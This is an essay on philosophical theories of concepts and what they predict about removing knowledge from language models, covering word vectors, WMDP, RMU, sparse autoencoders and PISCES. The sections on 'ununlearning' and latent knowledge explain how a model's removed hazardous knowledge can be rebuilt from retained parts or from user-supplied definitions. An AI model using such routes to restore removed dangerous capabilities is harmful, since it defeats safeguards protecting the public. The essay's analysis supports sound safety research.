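Two-factor theories divide a concept's meaning into its role in the head, which is holistic, and what it refers to, which needn't be. Block illustrates this with Twin Earth, Putnam's imaginary planet where the stuff in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical composition. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both notice that their pants are on fire, and both jump into a swimming pool. Their thoughts play the same role, which explains why they both jump, but the thoughts are about different liquids. The second factor explains how two people can disagree about tigers, however differently they think of them, since they are talking about the same animals.

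The two-factor theory also helps with similarity, because a holist can say that two people share the belief that cats are mammals if their beliefs are true in the same circumstances, even if they think of mammals differently. But Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two factors together, and why a concept couldn't have the role of WATER but refer to the number four. A holist who adopts the theory also concedes to the atomist that one factor, reference, doesn't depend on a concept's place among the others.

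*In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) concedes that holism has these problems in principle but argues that it avoids them in practice. That seems reasonable, but the holist still needs some measure of how much meanings differ in practice.

### Word vectors

Language models may provide such a measure. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, start from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. The simplest way to use it is to count how often each word appears near certain others. They give an invented example, shown here with a column for each animal:

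| | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| near "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| near "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| near "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

Each column is a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in space. A common way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Here "dog" and "cat" score about 0.61, while "bird" and "cat" score about 0.06. With a real vocabulary, the table has many thousands of rows.

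Newer methods train a neural network to predict words from their surroundings and use the network's weights as the vectors. In Word2vec, a widely used program from 2013, each word has one fixed vector. Large language models adjust a word's vector to fit the rest of the text, so "bank" gets one vector near the word "river" and another near "loan". Grindrod and colleagues argue that this adjustment refines the approach without abandoning it.

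Musil (2020) observes in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* that a single word vector has no significance outside its model. Training starts from random numbers, so the same word gets different coordinates each time the model is trained. Only the word's position relative to other words carries information.

Grindrod and colleagues base their defense of holism on a distinction that follows from this observation. Turning a map on a table moves every city but leaves the distances between cities unchanged. Likewise, a word's vector can move while its relations to other words stay the same. Movement of the vector is absolute instability, and a change in the word's relative distances to other words is differential instability. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. They also use relative distance to answer Fodor and Lepore's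 objection that someone must choose the basic dimensions of any space of meanings, such as blueness or height. In these models the dimensions are not meanings, and two spaces with different dimensions can still be compared by which words are near each other.

To measure the instability, the researchers built two small models and then enlarged the text each was built from. The first used one novel, Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only about 5,300 different ones. For every word, they counted the other words that occurred within ten words of it. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words.

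"Know" occurs 1,405 times in Stein's novel and three times in Hemingway's story. Adding the story changed nearly all the scores for "know", but only slightly. Its similarity to "understand", for example, went from 0.9523 to 0.9528, and its closest words stayed the same, in the same order. "Glass" changed more because it occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. Its closest words changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

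The researchers built the second model with Word2vec from 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words. They then added the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another 21 million. The ten words closest to "can" stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. "Atomism" went from 9 uses to 671, and three of its ten closest words changed, a modest shift given the roughly seventyfold increase in use. Some of that shift may be chance, because Word2vec starts from random values.

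Grindrod and colleagues conclude that the objection describes a real but harmless effect, because big changes stay mostly local and common words keep the rest of the system stable. They even count the sensitivity as a virtue, since "glass" should change when people start using it for something to drink from.

The experiments are small, and a list of nearest words is a crude measure. A more serious limitation is that words can be close in this space and still differ in inferential role. "Must" is the second-closest word to "can" in the Wikipedia model, with a similarity of 0.89. The two words fit into the same sentences, but very different things follow from "you can leave" and "you must leave". Stable distances therefore show that a word has kept similar neighbors, but not that a model still draws the same conclusions from it.

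### Whether language models are inferentialist

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's theory describes language models better than the distributional hypothesis does. Brandom gives a central place to what Sellars called material inference, such as the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". Logicians traditionally say this step leaves out a premise, that all apples are fruit, but Brandom considers it good without one. Language models seem to fit his account because nobody programs rules of logic into them, and they learn the step from the many texts in which people take it.

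Arai and Tsugawa add that models learn "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, and that nothing in the training text marks one as a truth about meaning and the other as a truth about cows. If so, Fodor and Lepore can't fault a model for not respecting the distinction. But people also learn both kinds of sentence from other people, without labels, and philosophers still disagree about whether the distinction exists. So learning both kinds the same way doesn't settle whether the learner ends up treating them the same way.

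The comparison also covers norms. After the initial training, developers often have people rate a model's answers and train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Arai and Tsugawa liken this to a community correcting its members. The likeness is imperfect because raters reward the answers they like, while Brandom insists on distinguishing what people do from what is correct.

Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge several other difficulties. Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings who can give and ask for reasons, and it isn't clear that a language model is one. The basic units of his theory are whole propositions, whereas a network computes with continuous quantities. He also holds that perception helps fix content, so his version doesn't fit a model trained only on text, though it might fit one that also learns from images. On balance, a loosely holistic reading of language models looks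 well supported, more so than Brandom's theory in particular. Even the looser reading is open to dispute, because researchers have found features inside these networks that look like separate concepts. Grindrod has since argued that a holist can accommodate them.

### What changes when a concept is gone

The strictest form of holism implies that removing VIRUS from a model changes every other concept in it, and that no engineering could prevent this. It also implies that teaching the model how many elephants live in Seattle changes every concept, so it gives a developer no reason to worry about removal in particular.

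If concepts can be similar by degrees, a neighbor changes more the more its role depends on the removed concept. MAMMAL would lose little if HORSE were removed, and by Lewis's standard it wouldn't change at all, since most of its role would remain. MASS would lose a great deal if FORCE were removed. On a two-factor theory, MASS might still refer to mass, but the model could do very little with it.

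The word-vector experiments suggest which neighbors are most at risk. Grindrod and colleagues added text, but their comparison can be read in reverse as a rough picture of data filtering. Leaving the Hemingway story out of the larger collection would barely affect "know" but would greatly affect "glass", because five of the seven uses of "glass" are in the story. By analogy, filtering out texts about viruses should have little effect on CELL, which appears throughout biology, and much more on CAPSID, the protein shell of a virus, which seldom appears in other texts. This is only a guess about removal, since the researchers never tried to remove a concept, and unlearning may behave differently from filtering.

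We can't determine from the geometry of the vectors how much change is too much. Grindrod and colleagues face the same question about conversation. They imagine a guest who says he likes peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. He and the cook had always meant slightly different things by the word, but the difference hadn't mattered before. They suggest that finding out how much difference people can tolerate may require observing where communication breaks down. For a model that has lost VIRUS, the equivalent would be to decide which uses of VACCINE matter and test whether the model still gets them right.

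## Molecularism: a concept depends on a few others

If molecularists are right, each concept comes with a short list of required inferences, and a thinker who couldn't make them wouldn't have the concept. Other beliefs can vary without changing the concept. A developer who had the lists for VIRUS and the concepts around it could predict what else a model would lose if VIRUS were removed.

### Learning a language in parts

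The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that holism makes languages impossible to learn. Children learn a language bit by bit, but if understanding any sentence required knowing the whole language, they couldn't understand one until they had learned it all. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), Dummett compared the holist's view of language to dominoes, where a player has to know all the rules to know what any one tile is worth. He thought a sentence was more like a message in a simple cipher, which a reader can decode by knowing only the symbols in it.

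He doesn't go as far as the atomists. Nobody could understand "That cow is lying down" without also understanding sentences such as "This cow is standing up" and "That horse is lying down". But the fragment of language a speaker needs for this is small, and could in principle be a whole language.

According to Dummett, most dependence between words runs one way. People have to know what a vindictive act is before they can understand what a vindictive person is, but not the reverse. He allows exceptions for small groups of words that people can only understand together, and suggests two examples, "red", "green", "blue" and "brown", and "father of", "mother of" and "child of". If he is right about the family words, the tie between MOTHER and FATHER is constitutive.

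Dummett allows a group to include only words that can always replace one another without turning sense into nonsense. This rules out a holist's reply that the entire vocabulary is one big group, but it is a test of grammar more than of meaning. Dummett also admits that allowing groups at all makes his position less sharp.

He also separates the sentences that give a word its meaning from those that merely use it. Understanding "fragile" involves understanding "That plate is fragile" but not "I'm afraid that I forgot that it was fragile", which a person can work out later from the words. Pinto (2001), in *The Justification of Deduction*, calls the first kind constitutive and the second collateral, and asks how people learn a word from its constitutive sentences if they first grasp those sentences only as wholes. Pinto borrows the philosopher Neil Tennant's answer that learners guess what whole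 sentences mean and how they are built, settle on word meanings that fit the guesses, and then use the words to understand new sentences. A holist would say that the guessing never ends, because some new sentence can always force the learner to revise a word's meaning.

The argument from learning is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Martin Jönsson argues that Dummett's problem arises only for a form of holism with three separate components, and that even this form fits one natural account of gradual learning. A holist who accepts degrees of similarity can also say that a child starts with rough versions of adult concepts and improves them.

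### A short list for AND

Christopher Peacocke, another British philosopher, tried to write the lists out. In his book *A Study of Concepts* (1992) he identifies each concept by its possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must do to have it. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a review of the book, sets out the condition for AND. It is the concept $C$ that a thinker has if they find these three inferences "primitively compelling", and do so because of their form:

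$$\frac{p \qquad q}{p\;C\;q} \qquad\qquad \frac{p\;C\;q}{p} \qquad\qquad \frac{p\;C\;q}{q}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are any two thoughts, and what is below each line follows from what is above it. An inference is primitively compelling if the thinker finds it compelling, hasn't derived it from anything else, and doesn't need to justify it by anything else to have the concept.

Peacocke adds that AND stands for whatever makes these inferences preserve truth, and the three inferences are enough to determine what that is. Since $p$ and $q$ both follow from $p\;C\;q$, the compound must be false whenever either part is false. Since the compound follows from $p$ and $q$ together, it must be true when both are true. That covers every case and gives the usual truth table for "and". All three inferences are needed. Without the one from $p\;C\;q$ to $p$, for example, $p\;C\;q$ could be true whenever $q$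 is true, even if $p$ is false.

Ludwig considers AND one of the most favorable cases for Peacocke, because its truth table exhausts its meaning, but he sees a difficulty even here. To find an inference compelling because of its form, a thinker presumably has to recognize that form, which takes some concept of two thoughts joined by a connective. If so, possession conditions can't explain how a mind first comes to have concepts. They could still correctly state which inferences a concept requires, and a developer needs only that.

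AND is also a poor guide to removal because it has hardly any required neighbors. Its required inferences don't depend on any other particular concept, since $p$ and $q$ can be about anything. Dummett points out that a person can understand "A or B" without understanding "A and B".

### A disputed list for VIRUS

A molecularist might say that to have the concept VIRUS, a thinker must infer that a virus can infect living things and that it multiplies only inside their cells. VIRUS would then depend on INFECTION and CELL. The thinker would not need any beliefs about which viruses cause colds or which came from bats.

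Both items on the list are open to doubt. Many people who say they have caught a virus don't know that it needs cells. The Dutch microbiologist Martinus Beijerinck, who studied a tobacco disease in the 1890s, thought its cause was a living fluid. He was wrong about viruses, but it would be odd to say that he wasn't thinking about them. Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book, doubts that having the concept DOG requires even the inference to ANIMAL. If dogs turned out to be Martian robots, a case he takes from Putnam, people could have the concept DOG and rightly reject the inference.

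One response is that the list describes full mastery, and that people can use a concept they haven't mastered. Peacocke accepts the philosopher Tyler Burge's claim that a community's use of words helps determine what its members think. In Burge's example, a patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient hasn't mastered the concept, but his mistaken belief is still about arthritis. Dummett similarly holds that a person with no scientific education means by "temperature" what scientists mean, and would readily admit not knowing what temperature is.

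This accounts for the patient with a cold, but the list now has to describe what a virologist knows, and it may be long. Dummett finds holism credible within a scientific theory, where terms get their significance from their role in the theory, but he denies that it extends to language as a whole. If VIRUS is a term of this kind, it depends on most of virology. The set of concepts it depends on would still be limited, but it would include a whole theory, so VIRUS could not be removed alone.

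### What puts an inference on the list

If Quine is right, molecularists can't pick out the required inferences by calling them analytic, so critics consider molecularism an unstable stopping point on the way from atomism to holism. In *A Case for Semantic Localism*, Devitt (1995) quotes Lepore and Fodor's joking suggestion that the inferences that give a concept its meaning might instead be distinguished by their length or by whether someone draws them on a Tuesday.

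According to Fodor, the closest Peacocke comes to a general answer is the test that two concepts differ if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Someone who knows that dogs are animals might be surprised to learn that barkers are animals. But if DOG and DOMESTIC CANINE are the same concept, nobody who knows that dogs are animals could be surprised that domestic canines are. The test therefore counts the link to DOMESTIC CANINE, but not the link to BARKER, as part of the concept DOG.

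Fodor replies with the case of Jones, who died in an explosion because he didn't know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same thing. Being told this would have saved him, so by Peacocke's test the words express different concepts, although they are synonyms. One could exclude Jones by applying the test only to people who fully understand both words. But then applying the test requires a prior idea of what the words mean, which the test was supposed to supply.

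Peacocke later relied on "implicit conceptions" and gave truth and reference a larger role in explaining what it is to have a concept. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) finds that the version with implicit conceptions still draws a doubtful line between what makes up a concept and what rests on factual belief.

Michael Devitt, who calls his view localism, thinks the critics ask for too much. In *Precis of Coming to Our Senses*, Devitt (1997) supposes that BACHELOR consists partly of its link to UNMARRIED. "All bachelors are unmarried" is then true by definition, in the sense that it reduces to the logical truth that whoever is unmarried is unmarried. But it doesn't follow that anyone can know this without evidence, or that no discovery could count against it. Devitt agrees with Quine that evidence can bear on any belief. His view depends on a fact about how the concept is put together,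 and people who have the concept may not know that fact. This seems a good reply to Quine, though a developer still has to find out which such facts hold.

Devitt explains why some links count as meaning and others don't by looking at why people describe one another's thoughts. They do it to explain behavior and to learn about the world. If a doctor believes that a patient has a virus, that belief helps explain why the doctor doesn't prescribe antibiotics, and it gives other people a reason to think that the patient has a virus. For Devitt, the links that belong to a concept are the ones that serve these purposes, and they have to be widely shared. Engineers and people who know nothing about machines can all believe that the wheel was an important invention, though they would infer very different things from it. Devitt draws a comparison with the term "capitalist", which economists find useful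 because it applies in many different economies, whereas a term that depended on every detail of one economy at one moment would apply only once.

These arguments count heavily against extreme holism, but they don't establish which inferences belong on a concept's list. An atomist can accept everything Devitt says about wheels and add that the number of inferences all those people must share is zero. Devitt thinks that some words must get their reference from direct causal links to the world, and he only expects many meanings to involve inferences. He also holds that a single word can have several meanings, which serve different purposes. VIRUS might then have one list for explaining what patients do and another for understanding what virologists do, and which list matters would depend on what the concept was needed for.

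The case that a concept depends on only a short list of others is very good for AND and reasonable for words like "father" and "mother". For VIRUS, nobody has a list that would withstand the objections, or a rule for writing one.

### Where the damage should stop

Suppose that VIRUS depends on a short list of concepts that includes CELL, and that CELL does not depend on VIRUS. Removing VIRUS would destroy any concept that depends on it, such as RETROVIRUS, but leave CELL intact. Removing CELL would destroy VIRUS, RETROVIRUS and much of the rest of biology. The loss is small only if few concepts depend on the one removed, so removing a specialized concept should destroy far fewer neighbors than removing a basic one.

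Even if each concept depends on only a few others, removing one can affect many more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* observe that even if only some inferences count toward meaning, they may link up until every term is entangled with every other. One-way dependence limits the spread. VIRUS depends on CELL but not the reverse, so losing CELL affects VIRUS, while losing VIRUS leaves CELL intact. When concepts depend on each other, losing any one of them can affect the whole group.

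Still, a molecularist should expect the losses that follow from meaning to stop somewhere, while a holist who thinks in degrees of similarity should expect them to shrink gradually with distance. To look for a boundary, a researcher would have to list the concepts that depend on VIRUS before removing anything. After the removal, the model should be unable to use the listed concepts in any inference, however the question is worded. Concepts off the list should survive even if they are just as close to VIRUS in subject and appear with it just as often in the training text. The pattern should recur in other models and with other removal methods, since a tie of meaning doesn't depend on how one network stores things. If a model clearly lost VIRUS and kept RETROVIRUS, that would refute a list that includes RETROVIRUS, though a molecularist could propose another.

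Researchers usually measure damage by scores on questions about nearby topics, and those scores could fade smoothly even if the boundary between concepts were perfectly sharp. Suppose that a model answers 85 percent of questions correctly on every topic, then loses VIRUS and nothing else. It now guesses among four options whenever a question requires the concept, and so gets a quarter of those right. With invented figures for how many questions require it, the scores would be:

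| Topic | Questions that require VIRUS | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses | 90% | 85% | 31% |
| Vaccines | 60% | 85% | 49% |
| Immune system | 30% | 85% | 67% |
| Plant anatomy | 0% | 85% | 85% |

The decline looks gradual only because the topics mix questions that need the concept with questions that don't. Shared storage could make it look even more gradual by damaging concepts unrelated in meaning to VIRUS. The list of inferences may also lack a sharp boundary, as it would if having the concept required most of them but no particular one.

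A holist can also accommodate a sharp drop in scores. Dummett concedes that an accurate holistic theory would often come close, locally, to a theory like his, much as Einstein's theory of gravity comes close to Newton's. A sharp drop can also have a cause unrelated to concepts. If unlearning had only taught a model to refuse any question containing the word "virus", its scores would collapse on exactly those questions, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that those were the questions that depended on the concept.

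## Is dangerous knowledge a separate body of facts or a consequence of ordinary science?

Most developers want a model that can explain how vaccines work but can't help anyone do harm, so they hope to remove the facts and skills that specialists learn beyond an ordinary biology education, rather than the whole concept VIRUS. Researchers disagree about whether this specialist knowledge can be separated from general science. On the separability view, it consists of things most users never need, and a developer can remove it and leave general science in place. On the reconstruction view, a model that still knows the science and reasons well can work much of it out again.

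### The case for a separate body of knowledge

The separability view underlies WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort knowledge into three levels in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Green is general science, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy. Yellow is expert knowledge close to something dangerous, and red is the dangerous information itself. They want to remove the yellow while keeping as much of the green as possible, and they expect the red to disappear with the yellow.

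Specialists wrote the WMDP questions about precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous material. A precursor is something a person must learn first, and a neighbor, in the WMDP paper's sense, is a similar but less sensitive topic. WMDP contains no red questions, because publishing them would help people who intend harm. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the released dataset.

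This design requires yellow knowledge to be *necessary* for red. On the reconstruction view, green knowledge plus enough reasoning is *sufficient* for yellow. Both claims could be true, in which case removing yellow knowledge would work only until the model derived it again.

Li and colleagues have some evidence for the first claim. They withheld 122 of their biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published questions, both before and after unlearning, so the published questions seem to be a fair stand-in for the sensitive ones. But this doesn't establish that the sensitive knowledge depended on the rest, because a method that disrupted everything on the topic would lower both scores either way.

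Their unlearning method, CUT (also known as RMU), aims to give the model a beginner's grasp of a topic. It takes the model's internal activity $M$ on a sentence saying that it is a novice at the topic, and subtracts the activity on a sentence saying that it is an expert:

$$h = M(\text{novice}) - M(\text{expert})$$

Training then pushes the activity on specialist texts in the direction $h$ and holds the activity on ordinary texts near its original values. Virologists and other approved users could still access the unmodified model.

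Li and colleagues think dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge in some fields than in others. In biology, they expect some knowledge to be useful mainly for attack, so a model could lose it and still help with countermeasures. Most knowledge of computer security is useful to both attackers and defenders. In chemistry, they use WMDP only to measure what models know, because they aren't sure unlearning would be worth the loss of general ability.

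The researchers also tried removing harmless school and university subjects, chosen because they seemed fairly separate from the others. Removing physics lowered the physics score from 38.8 to 22.2 percent and the mathematics score only from 34.6 to 33.5. This is weak evidence that the two can be separated, because guessing alone gets 25 percent and so the model had little mathematics to lose. Removing law lowered the score on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, from 71.3 to 32.4 percent. The method may have been too crude, or jurisprudence may never have been separate from law.

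Another finding fits poorly with the separability view. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers as the retain set, but their method worked better with unrelated text from Wikipedia. They explain that a retain set too similar to the forget set can teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. Perhaps the model only stores the two kinds of biology together, but even then, the papers that best define what it should keep interfered with removing the unwanted knowledge.

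### Axioms, theorems and a missing tiger

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue for the reconstruction view with an example about animals. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which a model derives from axioms or from other theorems. The example has six axioms (EAR, EYE, TAIL, BIG, STRIPED and GALLOPS) and three theorems:

$$
\begin{aligned}
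\text{CAT} &= \text{EAR} \land \text{EYE} \land \text{TAIL} \\
\text{TIGER} &= \text{CAT} \land \text{BIG} \land \text{STRIPED} \\
\text{ZEBRA} &= \text{BIG} \land \text{STRIPED} \land \text{GALLOPS}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a developer has to stop a model from reasoning about tigers, and an ideal method removes TIGER completely. The model still has CAT, which nobody wanted to remove, and BIG and STRIPED, which were kept because ZEBRA depends on them. Together, these are all the parts of TIGER, and a language model can use a new definition from a prompt without any change to its weights. If someone describes a big, striped cat, under any name, the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning".

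The developer could also remove one of the parts that make up TIGER, but this would also remove another animal. TIGER's definition uses every axiom except GALLOPS. Removing BIG or STRIPED also removes ZEBRA, and removing EAR, EYE or TAIL also removes CAT. Retraining from scratch without any text about tigers doesn't help either, because the model would still learn about cats and zebras, and no unlearning method can be expected to do better than retraining.

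If the definition of TIGER also included ROARS, a part not shared with CAT or ZEBRA, the developer could remove ROARS to block the derivation and leave CAT and ZEBRA intact. The separability view in effect assumes that dangerous knowledge has parts like this. Li and colleagues looked for such parts by writing questions about components that are mainly useful for attack. But removing ROARS leaves other concepts intact only while the model knows just three animals. Once it learns about lions, removing ROARS would damage LION too, and a large language model knows about many animals.

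The example also makes reconstruction look easier than it is. A model with the six axioms can represent a big, striped cat once somebody describes one, but the axioms don't establish that any exist. They form 57 combinations of two or more, and only three of these are animals in the example. The axioms give no reason to prefer a tiger to a cat that gallops. Shumailov and colleagues have in mind a user who supplies the missing definition. Without that definition, a model needs further evidence to tell which combinations are real.

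### Facts that no document states

Such evidence may be scattered through the training data. Bogen and colleagues call information latent if no training text states it but the model can derive it from patterns it has learned. Suppose one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. It follows, more or less, that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. A developer who searched the training data for statements of that fact would find nothing to delete. (The conclusion could also be false, because Carlos might join the party by video.)

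The other end of the spectrum holds what Bogen and colleagues call higher-order concepts, which are complex combinations of stated and latent information. Their examples include basketball, Marie Curie, justice and the ability to reason mathematically. They don't try to say where latent information becomes a concept. Deleting documents directly removes only what the documents state, so it works poorly on anything far along this spectrum. Bogen and colleagues think many potential dangers are of this kind, because the information being combined is harmless or has legitimate uses. Preventing a model from reaching the dangerous conclusion could mean leaving most of a school subject out of its training data.

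Barez and colleagues also argue that a fact can be fairly local, whereas a capability depends on combining many pieces of knowledge, often from several fields. A model that has lost a capability may therefore rebuild it from harmless fragments or reach the same result by another route. Removal can also reduce safety, because a model that knows nothing about a danger may fail to recognize it. These claims are plausible, but Barez and colleagues don't measure how often a model succeeds in recombining the fragments. The direct evidence comes from later experiments on inferring deleted facts.

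Some of the fragments may come from the user rather than the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that what people can do with an answer depends on what they already know. An innocuous detail might be all that an expert is missing, yet be useless to a beginner. For reasons like this, they advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". The computer scientist Ed Felten called a similar hope about computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer".

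### Derivable in principle and derivable in practice

The rules of chess fit on a page and logically determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer because the derivation is too long for anyone to carry out. Defenders of the separability view can make a similar argument about dangerous knowledge. Perhaps most of it does follow from ordinary science, but that doesn't help someone who has only the science and can't complete the derivation.

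Li and colleagues reason similarly when they say a high score on WMDP doesn't prove a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to put what it knows together in the right order. A model that can't combine expert facts it already has seems even less likely to derive those facts from scratch.

Long derivations are also error-prone. If each step is correct with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, then a derivation of $n$ steps is correct with probability $p^n$. If each step is 95 percent reliable, a 20-step derivation is correct 36 percent of the time, and a 50-step derivation only 8 percent of the time.

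Some knowledge is out of reach however well a model reasons. Bogen and colleagues mention drug discovery, where a model can propose new molecules but only experiments and trials can show whether they are safe to take. Other knowledge is tacit; people acquire it through practice and seldom write it down. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that some experts still regard equipment, materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices.

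This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024. Developers have since improved models by letting them use more computing power to produce intermediate steps before answering, which Bengio and colleagues say has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. In the simple formula above, small gains in reliability greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. The longest derivation it has an even chance of completing is about 14 steps at 95 percent reliability, 69 at 99 percent and nearly 700 at 99.9 percent. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than this.

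In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle on their own had doubled about every seven months, on average, since 2019. These tasks don't directly test whether a model can rebuild biological knowledge it lacks, but the trend suggests that the need for a long chain of reasoning is a much weaker barrier than it was.

The other obstacles have weakened less. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can rediscover unpublished scientific findings, so a model can reach a conclusion that appears nowhere in its training data. They also report that models can provide some tacit knowledge. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. But written advice doesn't give a beginner manual skill, and no model can deduce an experimental result that theory leaves open. A better reasoner can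 still narrow down which experiments are worth doing.

The systems that rediscovered findings presumably had the rest of their field to reason from, and a model that had lost a whole field would have much less. This may partly explain why, as Bengio and colleagues observe, filtering training data seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviors. Removal probably also lasts longer for arbitrary details, such as names and measured values, than for conclusions that follow from principles. In either case, a developer can't assume that what worked for one generation of models will work for the next. A model that can search the web may also be able to look up what was removed instead of deriving it.

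### What the theories predict

The three theories of concepts and the two practical views lead to different expectations on five questions that researchers can test:

| | Atomism | Molecularism | Holism | Separability view | Reconstruction view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a concept have its own place in the network? | Possibly, but it needn't | Possibly, but it needn't | Unlikely, since content lies in relations | Yes, or nearly | Makes little difference |
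| Does removal damage neighbors? | Only concepts built from the target | Only concepts that require the target | All of them, close ones most | Little, if the method is precise | Little, unless the supports go too |
| Does an edit to one fact spread? | To other beliefs, by reasoning; not to concepts | To concepts only if it breaks a required inference | To all related concepts, at least slightly | It can stay local | It should, and unedited facts may still imply the old answer |
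| Can a model infer a removed fact? | Yes, if other beliefs support it | Yes, if the required concepts survive | Yes, with slightly altered concepts | Seldom, for specialist facts | Often, and more as reasoning improves |
| Can it reconstruct knowledge it never learned? | Facts, yes; simple concepts only through a link to their objects | Yes, if it has the required concepts | Roughly, from the surrounding concepts | Seldom, because the derivation is too long or uncertain | Yes, given enough reasoning |

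These are the most natural readings, and defenders of each view could adjust some of them. A holist, for example, might accept that a network has a separate place for each concept, as long as that place's connections to other places determine what the concept means.

All three theories of concepts allow a model to infer a removed fact, so none of them can settle the practical dispute alone. They concern what it takes to have a concept such as *tiger*, whereas dangerous knowledge consists mostly of truths and skills. Fodor was an atomist about concepts but a holist about evidence, so his position fits well with the reconstruction view. A holist about concepts could still favor the separability view by arguing that some specialist knowledge is only weakly tied to other knowledge, so losing it would change other concepts very little.

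An atomist would also deny that the user Shumailov and colleagues describe restored the concept TIGER. The model gained BIG STRIPED CAT, a different concept that applies to roughly the same animals. Tiger cubs aren't big, and on Fodor's theory a person could think about tigers without knowing that they are cats. A molecularist who thinks TIGER requires CAT might say the user restored most of the original. The developer has failed either way, because the model can once again answer questions about tigers.

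The practical dispute depends on whether the target knowledge has parts that no other knowledge depends on, and on how far a particular model can reason from what remains. No theory of concepts addresses either question. These theories matter more for the side effects of removal, because they differ on how much damage to neighboring concepts a perfect method could avoid.

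## Whether a network stores a concept in a place of its own

A developer could remove a concept without affecting anything else if some part of the network held only that concept. Many individual neurons don't meet this condition because they respond to several unrelated things. The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. Deleting one of these neurons to remove POETRY would also damage DICE, which no theory of meaning would have predicted.

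### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why this happens by training very small networks on artificial data. The activity in one layer of a network is a list of numbers, which gives a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature corresponds to a direction in that space. If all the directions had to be at right angles to each other, there could be no more features than dimensions. Networks get around this limit by letting the directions overlap slightly, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

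When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the features interfere with one another. Suppose a network fits three features into two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart, and reads the strength of each by measuring how far the activity extends in its direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and the network can treat the negative readings as zero. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is only ½. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Poetry and dice are an example, since most sentences mention neither and hardly any mention both.

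To find the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity $x$ of one layer and tries to rebuild it from a few directions $d_j$, chosen from a very large collection:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the directions to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

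where the first term penalizes poor copies and the second penalizes using many features at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 directions for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which is 32 times the number of dimensions. Researchers then label each feature, usually by having a language model read the passages that activate it.

Adjusting a feature can also change what a model does. Grindrod describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers turned up a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude until its responses were only about the bridge and identified Claude as the bridge.

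### Editing a concept out of the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes PISCES, a method for deleting a concept's features from a model's weights. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights, each multiplied by the activity of one neuron. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break each vector down into features. It then selects features that mostly raise or lower the probability of words connected with the target concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. Wherever one of these features is strong in a vector, PISCES sets it to a negative value and converts the result back into weights.

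Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B and from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with four other methods, including RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. The table gives scores as percentages of the original model's score:

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Target after further training |
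|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
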